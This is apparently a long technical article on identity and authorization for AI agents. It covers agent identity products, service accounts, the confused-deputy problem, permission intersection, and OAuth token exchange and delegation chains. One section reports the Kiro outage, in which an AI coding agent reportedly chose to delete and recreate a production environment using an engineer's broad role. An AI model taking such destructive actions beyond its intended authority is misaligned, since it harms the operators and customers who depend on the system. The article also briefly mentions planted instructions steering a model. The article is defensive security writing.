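The registration rule does the same job as the trust rule for GitHub's subject, and it can also be too broad. If it gives the "release-agent" identity to every process run by the user "deploy", a log-cleaning script run by that user will get the identity too. SPIFFE also leaves permissions to other systems, so after identifying the caller as the release agent, the deployment service still has to check whether the agent may deploy to staging.

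### Identities built for agents

A service account or workload identity can represent an AI agent without modification. But vendors now sell identity types designed for agents, partly because companies may create so many agents. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* describes agents that exist for only a few minutes, and workflows that create and destroy them thousands of times a day. An ordinary service account tends to last longer, and somebody has to remember to remove it.

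Microsoft Entra Agent ID adds agents to Entra, the directory in which many companies manage their employees' accounts. Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release notes, dates its general release to April 2026. Microsoft builds the agent's record on a service principal, Entra's existing type of account for applications. The record contains:

- a unique identifier and a display name;
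- a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent;
- a link to a blueprint, the template from which the company created the agent;
- optionally, a linked user account for systems that only work with users, such as a mailbox.

The agent identity has no credentials of its own, so the blueprint uses its credentials to obtain tokens for each agent. If the company ran 20 release agents from one blueprint, an administrator could stop all 20 from authenticating by disabling that blueprint, but a thief with its credential could also obtain tokens for all 20. If the company instead divided the agents equally among four blueprints, one leaked credential would expose only five agents. For this reason, Microsoft's *Agent service principals* treats the number of blueprints as a security decision.

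A blueprint can use a stored secret or a credential that Microsoft's cloud platform manages for it. If the blueprint uses a stored secret, moving the release agent to Entra would only shift the problem of a permanent key in a file from the agent to the blueprint.

Entra's clearest addition to an ordinary service account is the sponsor, who decides whether the company still needs the agent. The sponsor can disable the agent but can't change its technical settings. An optional owner, usually a developer or administrator, manages those settings and the credentials. Entra requires at least one sponsor to create a new agent identity, whereas a company that lists the people responsible for its service accounts in a spreadsheet can still create an account without naming anyone. Microsoft also offers automatic transfer of sponsorship when a sponsor leaves or changes jobs.

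Naming a sponsor is only useful if the sponsor knows what the agent does. When someone creates an agent through another application and names no sponsor, Entra generally makes that person the sponsor, even though they may only have clicked a button. A group can also be a sponsor, and an agent can have up to 100 sponsors. If all of Dana's department sponsored the release agent, each member might assume that someone else was checking on it.

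Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how easy it is to recognize agents in the logs. One page describes distinct agent entries in audit and sign-in logs, but Microsoft also acknowledges that audit logs do not distinguish agents by default. Actions by agent identities appear as those of service principals, and actions by their linked user accounts appear as those of users. An administrator can look up the identifier or check the sign-in logs to identify agent entries. A company should test whether it can do this before an incident occurs.

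Amazon's AgentCore Identity keeps identity records for AI agents. According to AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity*, each record contains a name, a unique AWS identifier, creation and update times, and the web addresses to which other services return a user after granting access. AWS creates the record automatically when a company deploys an agent through AgentCore Runtime, and customers can create records themselves for agents that run elsewhere. All the records for an AWS account go into one directory.

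Unlike Microsoft, AWS does not enforce accountability. AWS's *Understanding the agent identity directory* recommends documenting each identity's purpose and ownership, but its sample records have no owner field. The "createdBy" field in one sample contains only "Manual", which doesn't identify anyone an investigator could contact.

AgentCore's main addition is a token vault, an encrypted store for credentials that agents use with outside services. If the release agent posts a Slack message after each deployment, an engineer might put the Slack token in the agent's configuration file. With the vault, the agent instead proves its AWS identity and retrieves the token when it needs to post. The vault makes an accidental leak less likely, but it doesn't change what the token allows or when it expires, if it expires at all.

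AWS's *Manage workload identities with AgentCore Identity* contrasts agent identities with "traditional service accounts that are tied to specific infrastructure". This overstates the difference, since many service accounts work from any computer that has the key. AWS's five maturity levels give a more useful comparison. The second level requires only a dedicated role for each agent, and the third introduces AgentCore Identity. AWS has an interest in ranking its own product above an ordinary role, but the order implies that a company can give its agents separate identities without buying a specialized product.

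| | Ordinary service account | Entra agent identity | AgentCore identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the credentials are | With the program or its platform | With the blueprint | The platform issues a token, and the vault stores credentials for outside services |
| Who answers for it | Whoever the company records | At least one required sponsor | An owner the company is advised to record |
| Main addition | None | Sponsors and shared control of many agents | A vault for outside credentials |

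Both products can also issue tokens that name a user as well as the agent, which matters when an agent works for a particular person.

Other vendors have their own versions. Alibaba Cloud's *Obtain a workload access token* describes calls with nearly the same names as Amazon's. The identity company Okta keeps a registry of agents from several sources. Okta's *Secure an Imported Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Agent* says an imported agent starts as "staged", meaning it appears in the registry but can't yet act on resources. That status presumably restricts only access through Okta, so the agent might still be able to use an AWS role.

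*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) warned that separate vendor systems would force developers to build the same connections repeatedly and leave companies with several security models, each with its own weaknesses. Vendors have since linked some of their products, and Microsoft now documents how to use Entra with agents on Amazon's platform. But linked directories still keep separate records of the same agent. If the release agent had records in Entra, AgentCore and Okta, an engineer who disabled it in Entra would still have to check whether it could get a credential through the other two.

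## The case for giving automation its own identity

The release agent could do its routine work with a token from Dana or with a service account of its own. The releases would look the same either way, and the difference would show when something went wrong or somebody left the company. The argument for a separate identity has five premises:

1. A person's permissions exceed what the automation needs.
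2. When a person and a program share an identity, the logs don't show which of them acted.
3. The company should be able to cut off the program without locking out the person, and the person should be able to leave without breaking the program or leaving it ownerless.
4. Defenses designed for people, such as a second login factor, don't protect a credential that software uses unattended.
5. A program that acts as a person can defeat a rule that requires two people.

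### Excess permissions

Dana's unrestricted token would give the agent all 14 of her permissions, twice as many as it needs for routine work. Of the seven extra permissions, five let the agent delete volumes or change roles, and two let it deploy and restart in production without asking the broker. With its own identity, the agent has only the seven routine permissions and has to ask the broker for the two production permissions.

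Broad accounts like Dana's seem to be common, though hers may be unusually powerful. In Palo Alto Networks' *Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of more than 2,900 security decision-makers, 96% said that people's accounts had far more access than their jobs required. The company sells identity security, and the figure is the share of respondents who reported the problem, not the share of accounts that have it. Still, an account that is too broad for an engineer's whole job will be a worse fit for an agent that does part of it.

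If every service the agent uses lets Dana limit a token to particular operations and environments, she can create one with exactly the seven permissions, and the first premise no longer favors a service account. But some services don't offer this. PocketOS could not have limited its token to web domains, because its hosting provider had no such option.

Dana also chooses her token's limits herself, unless the service lets the company review them. An administrator setting up a service account may be just as careless, but a new account usually starts with no permissions. If the administrator forgets to grant one the agent needs, the agent stops working and somebody notices. If Dana starts from a token with all her permissions and forgets to remove one, nobody notices until the agent uses it. Service accounts lose this advantage when tokens also start with no permissions.

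### Knowing who acted

Suppose an agent uses Dana's credentials, and the log shows that Dana deployed a version to production at 3 a.m. Dana, her agent or someone who stole her token could have done it. The engineer on duty has to decide whether to call Dana, stop the agent or revoke the token, but can't tell from the log who made the deployment. If the agent had its own identity, the engineer could conclude from an entry under its name that Dana hadn't deployed the version in the usual way, with her own credentials.

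A company can hold Dana responsible for an agent without recording its actions under her name, by giving the agent its own identity and recording her as its owner. Jason Meller, vice president of product at the password-management company 1Password, sensibly argues in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that whoever authorized an agent's access should answer for what it does, regardless of who typed the prompts. But an investigator also needs to know what happened, and at Bashi AI, Manji couldn't say afterwards which approvals under his own name had been his decisions.

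The company could also keep the shared identity and have the agent add a label to each request, such as "sent by release agent". This would help with honest mistakes. But the service can't verify the label, and a thief with the token could leave it out or copy it.

A separate identity is of little use for tracing problems if nobody keeps its logs or if many agents share it. A network administrator quoted by Help Net Security described an outage involving an agent's expired credential, which took a long time to trace because audit trails for non-human accounts were "basically nonexistent".

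### Revocation and departure

If the agent uses Dana's password and the company suspects a leak, it has to change the password and end her sessions. That could lock her out during the incident, when the company needs her. A personal token created only for the agent avoids this, because Dana or an administrator can revoke it without affecting her login. The need to revoke access is therefore a strong argument against sharing passwords and sessions, but a weak one against using a dedicated token.

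Dana's departure is harder to handle. If she leaves on a Friday and the company closes her account, the agent's token stops working and Monday's release fails. A manager may keep the account open so that releases can continue. The company then has an account with 14 permissions and nobody monitoring its use.

Personal tokens have a real advantage here, since Monday's failure forces the company to notice that the agent has lost the person who understood it. With a service account, the agent would keep running, possibly for years. A company that switches to service accounts therefore needs another way to notice when an agent loses that person. It can make the transfer of Dana's agents part of her departure, so that it gets the warning without the failed release.

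### Defenses designed for people

To let the agent work at night under her login, Dana has to save a session for it or turn off her second factor, which makes her own account less secure. A personal token skips the login, so the second factor doesn't protect it.

A service account has no second factor either, so this premise alone doesn't favor using one. It matters because a company can set different rules for separate identities. The release agent always runs as one particular job, so the company can issue its credentials only to that job and reject them from any network but the job's. Dana works from the office, home and trains, so the same restriction would stop her working. The company can instead require her to touch a physical security key before every production change, which an unattended agent couldn't do. If Dana and the agent share an identity, the company can apply only the rules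 that both can follow.

The company has to adopt such rules to gain anything. A service account whose permanent key works from any computer is no better protected than Dana's token.

### Approvals by two people

A two-person rule can be stricter in one respect when an agent shares its user's identity. If Dana's agent proposes a change under her name, a rule against approving one's own work also stops Dana from approving it. Once the agent has its own account, Dana looks like a second person, so the rule no longer stops her. GitHub therefore needed a special rule for changes by its Copilot agent.

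But an agent with Dana's identity can also approve other people's work. Suppose Luis's agent writes a change as Luis, and Dana's agent approves it as Dana. The record names Luis as the author and Dana as the approver, although neither may have looked at the change. Bashi AI's records had the same weakness.

With separate identities, the company can refuse every approval that comes from an agent. But unless it also records who asked for each change, someone can have an agent make a change and then approve it themselves, because the change and the approval come from different identities.

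### Testing the narrow personal token

Suppose Dana makes the best personal token she can. It has the seven routine permissions, expires after 30 days and can't approve anything, and no other program uses it. The table shows how far each premise still holds.

| Concern | With Dana's narrow token | Does the premise survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | The agent has seven permissions, none for deleting volumes or changing roles | No, if every service offers such tokens |
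| Unclear logs | The requests still carry Dana's name, though a service may also record which token sent them | Mostly |
| Revocation | The company can revoke the token alone | No |
| Departure | The agent stops when Dana's account closes | Yes |
| Defenses for people | The second factor doesn't protect the token | Yes, but a service account needs protection too |
| Two-person approval | The agent can't approve changes as Dana | Only where other tokens are broader |

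For one engineer with one agent, the narrow token removes most of the immediate danger and is much safer than a service account with a broad role. The case for separate identities becomes stronger as the company grows. If 50 engineers each ran two agents, the company would depend on 100 tokens whose limits the engineers had set themselves, and two agents would stop working whenever an engineer left.

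### The Kiro outage

Amazon's engineers use Kiro, an AI coding agent that the company also sells. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had been involved in an interruption of about 13 hours at AWS in December 2025. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) places it in one region of mainland China in mid-December, but gives no exact date.

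In the newspaper's account, as reported in Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report*, employees said Amazon often treated its AI tools like human operators and gave them similar permissions. Amazon would normally have required a second person to approve the changes, but the engineers involved didn't need that approval. A senior employee said there had been at least two production outages in recent months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

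Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and caused by user error. It said a misconfigured role had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

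Amazon's comments on the second event are harder to interpret. According to Financial Express, Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error", and that the second disruption had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon then published a statement calling the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" entirely false. These comments could both be true if something went wrong inside Amazon without disrupting an AWS service, so the denial doesn't establish that nothing happened.

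The two explanations of the December interruption are also compatible. An overly broad role would explain why the agent could delete the environment, and the agent's decision would explain why it tried to. Amazon is right that an engineer could have made the same mistake by hand. But according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", and the public evidence isn't enough to support that. Amazon has not published its internal review of the event.

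The public accounts suggest that Kiro acted with the engineer's permissions. If Kiro had used its own identity, without permission to delete a production environment, AWS would have refused the deletion however broad the engineer's role was. A separate identity would not have prevented the deletion if an administrator had given it a copy of the engineer's role.

If an agent has its own identity, a mistake in a person's role no longer passes to it automatically, although an administrator could still misconfigure the agent's own role. If someone at the release agent's company accidentally gave Dana the 15th permission, to change roles in production, an agent using her unrestricted token would have it too, while an agent with its own identity would still have seven permissions.

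Narrowing the engineer's role would also have worked. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. If they can't, an agent that borrows an engineer's identity has fewer permissions to misuse.

Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If people and agents share a role, a colleague who approves an engineer's access for an afternoon may also be approving everything the agent does with that access during that time. To review a deletion by the agent, the colleague has to see the agent's own request.

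### Stolen tokens, from SpotBugs to tj-actions

Unlike the Kiro case, an attack on GitHub pipelines in 2024 and 2025 involved theft. It shows what can happen when people's tokens are stored in automation and someone steals them. Gil, Hahami and colleagues reconstructed the attack in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* for Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks.

SpotBugs is an open-source tool for finding errors in Java programs. On November 28, 2024, one of its maintainers was having trouble with a pipeline in a secondary repository and changed it to use their own personal access token. Eight days later, an attacker exploited a weakness in the pipeline and stole the token. The token also worked in the main SpotBugs repository, so the attacker could move there and then to other projects.

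| Date | Stolen credential | Where the attacker found it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 6, 2024 | A SpotBugs maintainer's personal token | A secondary SpotBugs repository | The main SpotBugs repository |
| March 11, 2025 | The personal token of a maintainer who worked on both SpotBugs and reviewdog | The main SpotBugs repository | reviewdog, which publishes reusable pipeline steps |
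| March 11 to 14, 2025 | A bot account's personal access token | The pipeline of tj-actions/changed-files, which ran reviewdog's code | tj-actions/changed-files, another reusable step |

The attacker first used tj-actions/changed-files against an open-source project of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. Coinbase removed the affected pipeline within 90 minutes and told Gil and colleagues that the attack had done no damage. Twenty minutes after the removal, the attacker altered every published version of the step so that pipelines using it printed their secrets in their logs. More than 23,000 repositories used the step and were at risk, but it is unknown how many leaked a secret.

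The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirms only the end of this chain. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) reports that attackers compromised both reviewdog and tj-actions, and that the first compromise "potentially" enabled the second. Gil and colleagues treat that link as confirmed because tj-actions ran reviewdog's code. CISA doesn't mention SpotBugs, so the earlier steps rest on Unit 42's work. Its evidence includes activity logs and conversations with the maintainers, one of whom confirmed how the first token leaked. Unit 42 partly estimated the second token's reach.

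The theft supports the first premise most clearly. The secondary repository's pipeline needed access for its own work, but it contained a person's credential that also gave access to another repository. The second maintainer's token gave access to two separate organizations. A credential limited to one repository would have stopped the attacker from using it to reach others, whether it belonged to a service account, an app or a person.

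The case also shows why it causes trouble when automation shares a person's account. GitHub support contacted the SpotBugs maintainer about malicious activity under the maintainer's account. The maintainer then replaced all their tokens, including any unrelated to the theft.

The last stolen token complicates the argument because it belonged to a bot, and the bot's separate identity did not prevent the theft. The token had permission to change code that thousands of other projects ran. Gil and colleagues recommend fine-grained, short-lived tokens, a remedy that applies to both people's accounts and bots.

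The attacker waited 95 days before using the first token. If the token had expired 90 days after its creation, it would have stopped working by February 26, at least 13 days before the attacker used it. Expiry might not have prevented the attack, since the attacker might have acted sooner if they knew the expiry date. Gil and colleagues suspect that the attacker was waiting for a valuable target to start using tj-actions, which Coinbase did on March 7.

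### Evidence that service accounts are neglected

The most serious evidence against giving automation its own identity is that companies often manage non-human accounts badly. If they give those accounts broad roles, share them among programs and forget about them, moving an agent from Dana's token to a service account could make security worse. Three surveys from 2026 covered these problems.

| Survey | Respondents | Main findings on non-human accounts | Commercial interest |
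|---|---|---|---|
| SANS Institute, published in March | More than 500 security professionals, 85% in the US | 76% saw the number of such accounts grow, and 8% replaced more than three-quarters of their credentials every 90 days | Sponsors paid for the research |
| SpyCloud, June | 750 security staff at organizations with at least 500 employees, in North America and Europe | 31% of organizations that had suffered an identity event named these accounts as the most common way in | SpyCloud sells protection against stolen credentials |
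| 1Password, May and June | 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms | 33% of developers who use agents reported an incident at their company tied to over-privileged non-human identities | 1Password is building a product to issue credentials to agents |

The summary of SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 92% of organizations fail to rotate most of their credentials, meaning replace old ones with new ones, every 90 days. That figure seems too high. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, 59% rotate fewer than half and 15% don't know. Another 8% rotate more than three-quarters. The remaining 18% or so presumably rotate between half and three-quarters, which is still most of their credentials. Neglect is still common, and respondents feared that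 rotation would break their service accounts.

Greene (2026) says in the *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* that the sponsors had no role in the survey's design, data collection or analysis. But vendors benefit from the results. AuthMind, which sells identity security, offers the report on its website.

SpyCloud (2026) asked organizations that had experienced an identity-related event which route attackers most commonly used. Non-human identities that were exposed, compromised or over-privileged came first at 31%, ahead of phishing at 17%. The 31% is a share of organizations, although Infosecurity Magazine reported it as a share of intrusions. Since 68% of those surveyed had experienced an event, about 21% of the whole sample named non-human identities.

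SpyCloud's category also combines API keys, tokens and service accounts. A respondent might reasonably include the SpotBugs maintainer's personal token because a pipeline was using it. The result is therefore poor evidence that service accounts are more dangerous than personal tokens in automation. More tellingly, 95% of respondents thought they had adequate visibility of their non-human accounts, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that only 36% monitored them.

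The 1Password survey, reported by Help Net Security, asked more directly about agents. Forty percent of developers let agents keep access to systems and secrets after a task ended. About a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files. When asked who is held accountable if an agent causes harm, 5% chose the agent itself. The answers are self-reported, and several respondents may work for the same company and be describing the same incident, so the 33% in the table doesn't mean that a third of companies had an incident.

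Human accounts are also a common source of breaches. Security Management reports that in a survey of 5,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders by Sophos, another security company, weak management of human identities accounted for more than 60% of the root causes of breaches. These surveys show that service accounts are much easier to create than to manage, but none compares the same automation under a person's credential and under a service account, which is the comparison the argument needs.

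The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), based on another survey of IT and security professionals, concludes that AI magnifies existing problems with ownership and credentials more than it creates new ones. If that is right, the remedies are mostly known, and the hard part is getting companies to apply them.

### Owners, inventory, rotation and expiry

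By default, a personal token belongs to someone and usually stops working when that person leaves. A service account has neither safeguard unless the company adds it, so the response to the survey evidence has to include adding both.

The company names Dana as the release agent's owner and her manager as the deputy. Dana has to know what the agent does, answer questions about it and decide whether the company still needs it. She can switch it off, but she can't sign in as it. If she could sign in as it, the service account would be a second account for Dana, and an approval rule might count her as two people. When she leaves, the personnel department can't complete her departure until someone else accepts ownership of the agent.

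An inventory should list every non-human account with its owner, purpose, roles, last use and next review date. Somebody has to compare this list with the accounts that exist in each service, because nobody will have listed a forgotten account. If the storage service has 23 non-human accounts and the inventory lists only 20 of them, the company looks for owners for the other three and disables any that nobody claims. It disables accounts before deleting them because one that looks unused may belong to a job that runs once a quarter.

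Rotation limits how long a stolen key works. The fear of breaking things is reasonable if 12 programs share one key, since all 12 have to switch before the company can revoke the old one. With one account per program, an engineer can replace a key safely:

1. The engineer creates a second key while the first still works.
2. The program starts using the new key.
3. The engineer checks the log until the old key has gone unused for a full working cycle.
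4. The engineer disables the old key, waits to see whether anything fails, and then deletes it.

If the company replaced the key every 90 days, a thief could use a copied key for up to 90 days, or 45 on average if the theft came at a random time. The release agent's workload identity is safer because its credentials last an hour and there is no stored cloud key to replace. The company still has to review the rule for which job can get those credentials.

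Rotating a key doesn't remove excess permissions, so a new key for an account that can delete every volume is as dangerous as the old one. At each review, the owner should compare the account's permissions with its recent use and ask an administrator to remove those it no longer needs. A permission for an occasional job may look unused, so a person should check before removing it.

The company can also set each agent's account to expire after six months unless its owner renews it. An owner can click "renew" without thinking, as people do with approval prompts, but must at least still work there and respond. If each of 20 agents needs 15 minutes of review twice a year, the reviews take only ten hours a year, plus the time to fix any problems found.

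With these measures in place, the argument supports a separate identity for any agent that works unattended or that the company expects to outlast one person's involvement. The agent's permissions have to match its own work, and no other program should share its account. The argument doesn't support replacing a narrow personal token with a broad service account that nobody owns, which would make the agent harder to notice and might give it more access.

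A narrowly scoped personal token is still reasonable for a short task that Dana supervises herself, such as an afternoon's experiment in the test environment, if the token expires that evening. A separate account would need an owner and an inventory entry, and somebody would have to clean up the records later. If the agent is still running the following week, the company should give it its own identity.

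## Agents that act for a particular user

The release agent does its night work under its own identity, but it also takes requests from people during the day. Sam, an intern, has only one of the company's 15 permissions, which lets him read test logs. He asks the agent for yesterday's production logs. The agent's program sends the request to the log service with the agent's own credential. Because the agent is allowed to read production logs, the service returns them, and the agent shows them to Sam.

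All the roles in this case are correct. Sam's role excludes production logs, and the agent needs them to check its deployments. The service wrongly checked only the agent's permissions, although the logs were for Sam.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

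Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

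Having the compiler check file names would not have worked well, because somebody would have had to update its list of sensitive files whenever a new one appeared, and some users might have had good reason to write in that directory. Hardy argued that the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer's permissions and its own, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the customer's. The compiler's request to open the billing file would have failed under the customer's authority. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a customer without access to the billing file could not pass a capability for it.

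The release agent is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the customer's output, so they could attach the right authority to each. The agent's model determines its operations as it runs, so something outside the model has to select the authority for each one, just as it has to control when a role is activated.

### The intersection rule

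A simple rule prevents Sam from getting the logs. When an agent works for a user, it may use only permissions that the user has, that the agent has, and that the current task calls for:

effective permissions = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ G(task)

P stands for the permissions a principal holds and G for those the company grants to that kind of task. In *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose a similar approach, in which the authorization system checks every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has at that moment through delegation and scope.

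The company grants three permissions for questions about logs, one for reading them in each environment. The table applies the rule to four requests.

| Request | User's permissions | Agent's permissions | Task's grant | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam asks for production logs | 1 | 7 | 3, for reading logs | 1, for reading test logs, so the request fails |
| Dana asks for production logs | 14 | 7 | 3, for reading logs | 3, so the request succeeds |
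| Dana asks for a release, and Luis approves it | 14 | 9 | 2, for reading logs and deploying in production | 2, so the release goes ahead |
| Dana asks the agent to delete the production volume | 14 | 7 | 1, for deleting that volume | 0, because the agent lacks the permission |

Sam could also have given the agent his own token to use instead of its own credential. The log service would then have refused to return production logs, which solves his case. This works badly for Dana, whose unrestricted token would give the agent all 14 of her permissions, including deletion of the production volume, just to answer a question about logs. Under the intersection rule, the agent would have only three permissions, all read-only.

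The rule is too strict for some of an agent's work. It would have protected the billing records from Tymshare's compiler, but it would also have stopped the compiler from saving its statistics, because customers had no permission to write to the statistics file. The release agent has similar duties, such as recording each request in a usage log that Sam can't edit. Its program should write these records under the agent's own authority, and always to the same file, so that neither Sam nor the model can choose the destination.

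The company may also want to tell Sam something he couldn't find out himself, such as whether last night's deployment worked. A separate tool could read the production logs with its own permissions and return only "succeeded" or "failed". Sam would need permission to use the tool but not to read the logs. A tool that answered any question about the logs would, in effect, let Sam read them.

The rule also doesn't cover what the agent has already read. If the agent fetches production logs for Dana and later answers Sam from the same context, the log service gets no second request that it could refuse. The company can prevent this by starting a new session for each user.

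Group conversations are more difficult. South pointed out in 2025 that no popular protocol supported agents shared by people with different permissions. If Dana and Sam both read a channel, the agent can safely post only what both may see. That leaves test logs, which are of little use to Dana, so it would be better to answer her privately. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the related question of how to tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. Information can become more sensitive when combined, and checking each source separately would miss that.

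### Two identities in one token

To apply the rule, the log service needs proof that the request involves both Sam and the agent. A note added by the agent's program that the work is for Sam isn't enough, because a planted instruction might get the model to name Dana instead.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to provide it and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When the agent impersonates Sam, the log service can't distinguish it from him and treats the request as Sam's. When Sam delegates to the agent, the agent keeps its own identity and the service can identify it as acting for him. Either arrangement can limit what the agent may do and for how long.

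An exchange for Sam's request to see test logs takes four steps:

1. Sam signs in, and the agent's program receives a token that identifies him.
2. The program sends this to the company's authorization server as the subject token. It adds the agent's own token as the actor token, and specifies the service it wants to call and the access it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy, and issues a new token.
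4. The program sends the new token to the log service with the request.

If the company chooses delegation, the main contents of the issued token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "sam",
  "act": { "sub": "release-agent" },
  "aud": "log-service",
  "scope": "read-test-logs"
}
```

| Field | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The person for whom the agent is working | Sam |
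| `act` (actor) | The principal that is acting now | The release agent |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that should accept the token | The log service |
| `scope` | The access that the token allows | Reading test logs |

A real token would also have an issuer, an expiry time and a signature. Without the `act` field, this would be an impersonation token.

Adopting the standard doesn't guarantee delegation. The actor token is optional, and even when a program sends one, the authorization server decides whether to put both identities in the new token. The standard also doesn't require the server to compute the intersection of the user's and agent's permissions. If the log service ignored the scope and checked only the agent's permissions, Sam could still get the production logs, even though the token correctly named him. A company should therefore test the whole path with a user like Sam,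 who has less access than the agent.

Combining requests in one token can also give an agent more access than it needs. Jones and colleagues explain that a request listing several services and several kinds of access asks for every kind of access at every service. Suppose staging and production each have their own service, and the agent needs to read production logs and deploy to staging. If its program requests one token with both kinds of access for both services, the agent gets four permissions, including deployment to production. Two separate tokens, one for each service, would give it only the two permissions it needs.

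The authorization server should also require any program requesting a token exchange to prove its own identity. Otherwise, anyone who steals Sam's token can exchange it for tokens that work at other services.

### Why a tool server shouldn't forward a token

Agents often reach a service through a tool server. The release agent might send Sam's request to a log-search server, which then calls the log service. The log-search server is easiest to program if it forwards the token it received.

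The Model Context Protocol's 2025 specification forbids a tool server from passing a client's token on to another service. The server must accept only tokens issued for that server, and to call another service it must use a separate token meant for that service.

Forwarding works only if the log service accepts a token meant for the log-search server, or if the token covers both. In either case, a compromised log-search server could use the tokens people sent it to make requests to other services. If 50 engineers use the server, an attacker might gain the access of all 50. Requests from the agent would also be hard to distinguish from requests from the log-search server at the log service.

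Because the rule prevents forwarding, the tool server needs another way to get access. In 2025, South described this step as not yet fully standardized, so developers often wrote their own solutions. With token exchange, the log-search server can trade Sam's token for a narrower one addressed to the log service. In Jones and colleagues' example, the new token lasts one minute. A tempting alternative is to give the server a powerful service account and use it for everybody, but this makes the server a confused deputy.

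### Agents that call other agents

The release agent may pass part of its work to another agent. Suppose Dana asks why production is slow, and the release agent asks a log-search agent to look for errors. The log-search agent also clears out old log storage, so it has six permissions, which let it read logs and delete volumes in all three environments. If it used all six for every caller, the release agent could get it to delete the production volume, which the release agent's own roles don't allow.

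Applying the intersection at every step prevents that. Let A₀ be the user's permissions. The authority of the k-th agent in the chain is

Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ ∩ P(agent k) ∩ Gₖ

where Gₖ contains the permissions that the user or the previous agent passes on for this part of the task. Dana starts with 14. The release agent has seven and the task's grant covers reading logs, so it works with three. It passes on only the permission to read production logs, which leaves the log-search agent with one. Because each step can only remove permissions, a long chain never has more authority than a short one. Researchers call this attenuation.

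The token can also record the chain. When the log-search agent calls the log service, its token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "log-search-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "release-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "log-service",
  "scope": "read-production-logs"
}
```

The outer actor is the one making the request, and the inner one acted earlier. Under Jones and colleagues' rule for access decisions, the log service considers only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the service must not grant or refuse access because the release agent appears in the chain. Any narrowing of access therefore has to happen when the authorization server issues each new token. If the server copied Dana's full access into the new token's scope, listing every actor wouldn't reduce it.

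This rule has an advantage when an agent only plans and assigns work. Suppose a planning agent with no permissions of its own asks the release agent to deploy to staging for Dana. Under the formula, the release agent would then have no permissions either. The company could give the planning agent every permission its helpers might need, but that would make it a very attractive target for attackers. It is safer to distinguish permissions an agent may use from those it may only pass on. The staging service would then accept the release agent as the current actor but refuse a direct request from the planning agent.

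Ibrahim and Li doubt that tokens are suitable for delegation. Recursive delegation needs a series of nested tokens, and a token's contents stay fixed after a server issues it, even if circumstances change. For example, someone might allow an agent to read their email only from inside the company's network, but the agent could leave that network after the server issues the token. They propose that the authorization system store delegations in a graph of relationships and check the graph on each request, along with conditions such as an expiry time. Their design adds these checks to a company's existing rules instead of replacing them. It can respond to changes faster than a signed token, but every service has to be able to reach the graph and rely on it being correct.

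The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has several drafts that extend the token approach. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about identity for agents, mentions three:

- Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the context of a request through a chain of calls, and to help ensure that authority narrows on the way.
- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets an application use proof of a company login to obtain access to another application.
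- Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) deals with programs that have to prove their identity across different systems.

According to McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), existing standards offer useful parts, including the `act` field, but no consistent way to describe a delegated actor across different types of token or to state what type of actor it is. A token may therefore identify "release-agent" as acting for Dana without identifying it as an AI agent. The document is an individual's proposal, and its April version expires on November 1, 2026, so it is too early for companies to build on its details.

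### When permission ends but the work continues

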